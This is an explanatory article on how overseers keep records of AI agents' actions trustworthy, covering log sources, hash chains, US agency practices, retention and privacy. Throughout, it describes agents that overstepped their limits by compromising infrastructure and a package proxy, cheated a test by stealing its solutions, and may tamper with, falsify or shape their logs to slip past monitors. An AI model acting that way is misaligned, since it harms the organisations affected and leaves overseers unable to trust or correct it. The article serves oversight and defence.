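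OpenClaw keeps nearly all of these files in one folder in the user's home directory. It can run shell commands, so an agent working under that user's account could probably edit its own transcripts unless the owner had used the software's option to confine it to a sandbox. The folder is therefore useful for explaining an honest mistake, but unreliable for investigating an agent that may have tampered with its record.

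A model provider can store every request that reaches the model and every reply. An agent on a customer's machine can't edit that copy, but the agent supplies much of the text in it. If a tool returns a false result, the provider stores that false result. Agents are also less separated from the stored copy when a developer runs them on its own systems, as OpenAI did in July, when agents compromised parts of its infrastructure.

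The host machine's operating system can record activity in more detail than a transcript does. If an agent runs a script that opens fifty files, the transcript may contain only the command that started the script, while the host's record can list all fifty. An agent with administrator rights could alter this record or switch it off. If each entry is immediately sent to another machine, the agent can still stop later entries but can't alter those already sent. Overseers should treat an unexplained gap in a host's entries as an alarm.

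A network gateway is a machine that all of an agent's outside traffic has to pass through. It doesn't depend on the agent's software, and unusual network traffic alerted UK AISI to its incident in July. But a gateway can't record a file that the agent reads locally, and encrypted traffic may reveal only where a request went and how large it was.

Agents can also attack the gateway. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents in the July incident found a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy, which he identifies as a JFrog product. A package proxy is a specialised gateway that fetches software from the internet for other machines. An agent that takes over a gateway may also be able to change the gateway's log, which is a good reason to store the log on a separate machine.

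The service that the agent acts on, here the file server, writes its own log of the requests it receives. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* argues that companies should keep this log out of the agent's reach and treat the agent's account of itself as an unverified claim. When an outside vendor hosts the agent, the vendor holds the transcripts, so the customer may have little besides this log to check. The article's author co-founded Mitiga, a security company, and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument is sound.

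A service's log is much less useful if several agents share an account. The file server might record that the company's "automation" account opened a personnel file, but overseers couldn't tell which of 300 agents did it. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes a related warning, issued by six national cybersecurity agencies in May 2026, that when an agent with too many permissions acts under a trusted identity, "the system produces audit logs that appear legitimate and delay detection". Giving each agent its own account would help overseers trace an action to a run, although the entry could still look routine.

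Overseers can learn more by comparing records that different systems keep. Suppose a transcript shows 12 requests to the file server and the server's log shows 15 from the same agent. The three extra requests might be automatic retries or requests made by a script, but the discrepancy gives overseers a reason to investigate. To hide a request from this comparison, an agent would have to alter both records consistently, which is harder than altering one unless the same stolen password opens both systems.

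### How Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack

Hugging Face used different records to detect the July attack and to reconstruct it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model separated real signals from everyday noise in the company's security telemetry, and the connection between several signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its side. Hugging Face's records therefore revealed the attack when OpenAI's had not, but Hugging Face still could not tell from them which model was responsible.

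Hugging Face reconstructed the attack in detail from the agent's logs on a code sandbox that the agent had used. Its later technical account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of more than 160 an hour.

Logs from a sandbox where the agent worked are less independent than Hugging Face's own telemetry. They are trustworthy if the sandbox's operator stored them where the agent could not change them. They could still be incomplete, because the 17,600 actions are only those that Hugging Face could recover. Comparing them with Hugging Face's server logs would be a good test of both sets of records, since an action that reached a server should appear in both.

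Most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reported, but together they gradually opened a path into the company's systems. This record is difficult to summarize because a summary of the typical action would describe a failure and could easily leave out the few actions that succeeded.

Hugging Face used language models to read the full log and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had a similar problem with harmless logs. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Organisations that expect to investigate agents should check in advance that their reviewer model will accept such material.

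### Append-only storage and hash chains

Append-only storage lets a system add log entries but not change or delete them. It is a sensible default, but software enforces this restriction, so somebody with enough access to the storage system may be able to turn it off. A hash chain can expose changes to old entries, though it can't prevent them either.

A hash function, H, turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a different text that gives the same one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it:

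h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i).

Here e_i is the i-th entry, h_i is its code, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. Each fingerprint in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's ledger covers a single event. Linking the codes also protects the order of the entries and can expose deletions.

Suppose the company's agent makes three requests to the file server. The codes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Event | Code |
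|---|---|---|
| e_1 | Opened the northern sales report | h_1 = H(h_0, e_1) = 4b7a |
| e_2 | Opened a personnel file | h_2 = H(h_1, e_2) = e90c |
| e_3 | Saved the northern sales report | h_3 = H(h_2, e_3) = 17d3 |

If the agent later changes the second entry to "Opened the southern sales report", the new text gives a different code, say 52f8, which doesn't match the stored e90c. The agent could replace e90c with 52f8, but the third entry would then fail the check, because the software had calculated 17d3 from e90c. So the agent would have to change the third code too, perhaps to c06b.

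The altered log is now consistent from beginning to end, so anyone who checked it on its own would find nothing wrong. The company therefore needs to keep the latest code somewhere else. If it sent 17d3 to a separate machine when the agent saved the report, it can compare that code with c06b, the code the log now ends in, and see that somebody has changed the log. The same comparison would expose the removal of the last entry, which would leave a consistent two-entry log ending in e90c.

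The saved code shows that the log changed, but not what changed. To find the altered entry, the company would also need saved copies of the earlier codes, and to restore the original text it would need a copy of the log. Entries written since the last saved code are unprotected, so if the software saves the code once an hour, an agent could rewrite up to an hour of its history. Saving the code after every entry or every few seconds is better.

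A hash chain can't reveal an event that the server never logged. If the server had failed to record the personnel file, the log would contain two entries linked directly to each other, and the saved code would match.

A chain also can't detect an entry that was already false when the software recorded it. If the server had logged the second request as the southern sales report from the start, the chain would have preserved the error. The falsified transcript entries in the July incident were probably of this kind, because the false output was already there when OpenAI's software recorded it. A chain protects a record only once it is written, so overseers still need a second system's record to check whether the entry was true.

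### What US agencies ask for

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents in which agents exceed their limits. Their title uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision.

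The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask operators to limit agents' network access to a strict list of approved destinations and to route any necessary access through a monitored gateway. They also want operators to have shutdown policies in case a monitor fails or is tampered with. Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should confirm that logging and monitoring work.

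The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the requests about logging in more detail. Operators should:

- monitor the model, the agent's software, the host machine and the network
- make sure that agents cannot reach or interfere with monitoring processes and logs
- keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs from which an investigator could reconstruct the agent's path, tool calls and reasoning
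- preserve rejected actions and tool calls as well as completed ones, as far as an investigation needs them
- treat the output of a monitored model as something that may contain an attack on the monitor

The last request closely matches Rein's argument about untrusted input. Searches can cover failed attempts only if operators keep records of rejected actions. Operators could make logs tamper-resistant by using a hash chain and storing its latest code elsewhere.

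The agencies also want people to verify the key facts of an incident, and models from outside the original model's family to cross-check them. The investigation of the July incident would have fallen short on the cross-check, because GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts of runs it had taken part in, and all the named reviewer models came from OpenAI.

The four monitored layers cover every recording place in the table except the service the agent acts on. TechRadar objects that they leave out identity records, such as which account or access token an agent used, even though agents don't write these records themselves. The criticism is fair for companies that deploy agents, because much of their evidence is in the logs of their file servers, code repositories and cloud accounts. It matters less for a developer testing agents in a closed environment, where few agents should reach an outside service.

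Identity records would not be enough on their own. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop in May, with more than 400 participants, found that conventional monitoring of networks, machines and identities may not capture unauthorised agent actions. The workshop's recommendations included recording activity in the model's reasoning as well. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents and may update its general guide to log management.

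The practices are not legally binding, but The National Law Review predicts they will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. A developer that let its agents write to their own logs could then find it harder to defend that choice after an incident.

### Actions without reasons

The records that are hardest for an agent to change usually reveal the least about its purpose. For example, a file server can record that an agent opened a salary file at 02:14, but not whether the agent was stealing data, following a badly worded instruction or looking for a missing total. Gruber and Hilgert argue that investigators need to establish what happened on the machine and also compare what the agent did with what its user asked for, knew about and intended.

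Hugging Face had to infer the attacker's purpose from its actions, and concluded that the agent was trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. That was reasonable given its evidence, but the motive looks less simple in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, because the agents were also worried about how a scorer would judge them. Hugging Face could not have learned of that worry from its logs.

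Running the agent again may not show why it acted as it did. Gruber and Hilgert note that the same input can produce different actions or traces, because the model's choices vary and depend on a changing context. An investigator who repeats a task and sees no visit to the salary file has learned little about why the first run included one. The original reasoning is therefore worth keeping, even though the agent wrote it and it may be unclear or misleading.

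### Volume and privacy

Low-level records are also much longer than lists of tool calls. If 300 agents each took 400 actions in a night, and each action caused an average of 100 entries on the host machine, there would be 12 million entries. A rule that wrongly flagged only one entry in 10,000 would still raise 1,200 false alarms a night.

Storing these entries is easier than reading them, so a company could keep them all and search only the relevant ones when it has a question. To learn whether any agent opened a personnel file, it could search the file server's log for agents' requests to the personnel folder, which should be few. If the server records every request and each agent has its own account, finding no such requests is strong evidence that no agent opened a personnel file on that server. The search would not detect access to copies stored elsewhere.

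Records may be needed long after an action. TechRadar gives three examples from 2026. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. A service that deleted its logs after 60 days would have lost the relevant entries in each case.

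Keeping everything for longer creates a privacy problem. OpenClaw's folder, for example, contains login credentials, conversations, and users' images and voice notes. A central archive of this material would be valuable to a thief, and perhaps to a misbehaving agent with access to it. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the October practices, before an incident happens, with their deletion schedules and their duties to limit personal data.

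One compromise is to keep a short entry for each action for a year or more and delete the full text sooner. The entry could contain the time, the account, the type of action and a hash of the full text. If the software builds the chain from these entries, deleting the text does not break it, and anyone who later produces a copy of the text can prove that it is genuine. But a thief could work out a short text, such as a salary, by hashing likely values until one matched. Adding a random value to the text before hashing, and deleting that value with the text, would prevent this.

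Once text is deleted, nobody can examine it to answer a new question. A company that deletes its agents' reasoning after 30 days might be able to prove on day 72 that an agent sent a message, but not find out why.

### Why an intact record does not prevent log shaping

An agent that shapes its log leaves true entries in place, so the overseer can still find nothing even when every protection described above works perfectly. The table applies the recall formula to the invented figures used earlier.

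| | Recorded | Kept in summary | Found by query | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Agents delete half of the entries | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Agents shape their logs | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Agents shape their logs, and the record is perfect | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

Deleting log entries and shaping the log do the same damage in this example. A hash chain would expose the deletions, and a copy of the log would restore the missing entries. But even a perfect record raises recall by only about one percentage point against shaping, because the losses occur when the summarizer reads the record.

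Low-level records can still make shaping harder. An agent can give many different reasons for opening a file, but the file server's log will contain the file's name whatever the agent writes. Fixed rules can search for that name, but they can't help much when the action is permitted and only its purpose is wrong. If an agent is allowed to read the customer list to send invoices, the log entry will look the same when it reads the list for some other reason.

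True entries can also distract a reader. Hugging Face reports that its models had to separate genuine impact from "decoy activity" in the attacker's log. It does not describe the decoys, so it is unclear whether the agent meant them to mislead. Either way, hashing the log would not have helped the models tell the two apart, because the decoys were also real events.

The same risk returns whenever overseers give low-level records to a summarizer. A company with 12 million host entries a night will want a model to condense them, and that model could leave out a single file access for the same reasons other summarizers do. Overseers can avoid this by searching the records directly when they have a specific question, such as who opened the personnel folder. For a broad question, such as whether any agent did something harmful, a model still has to decide which true entries to mention.
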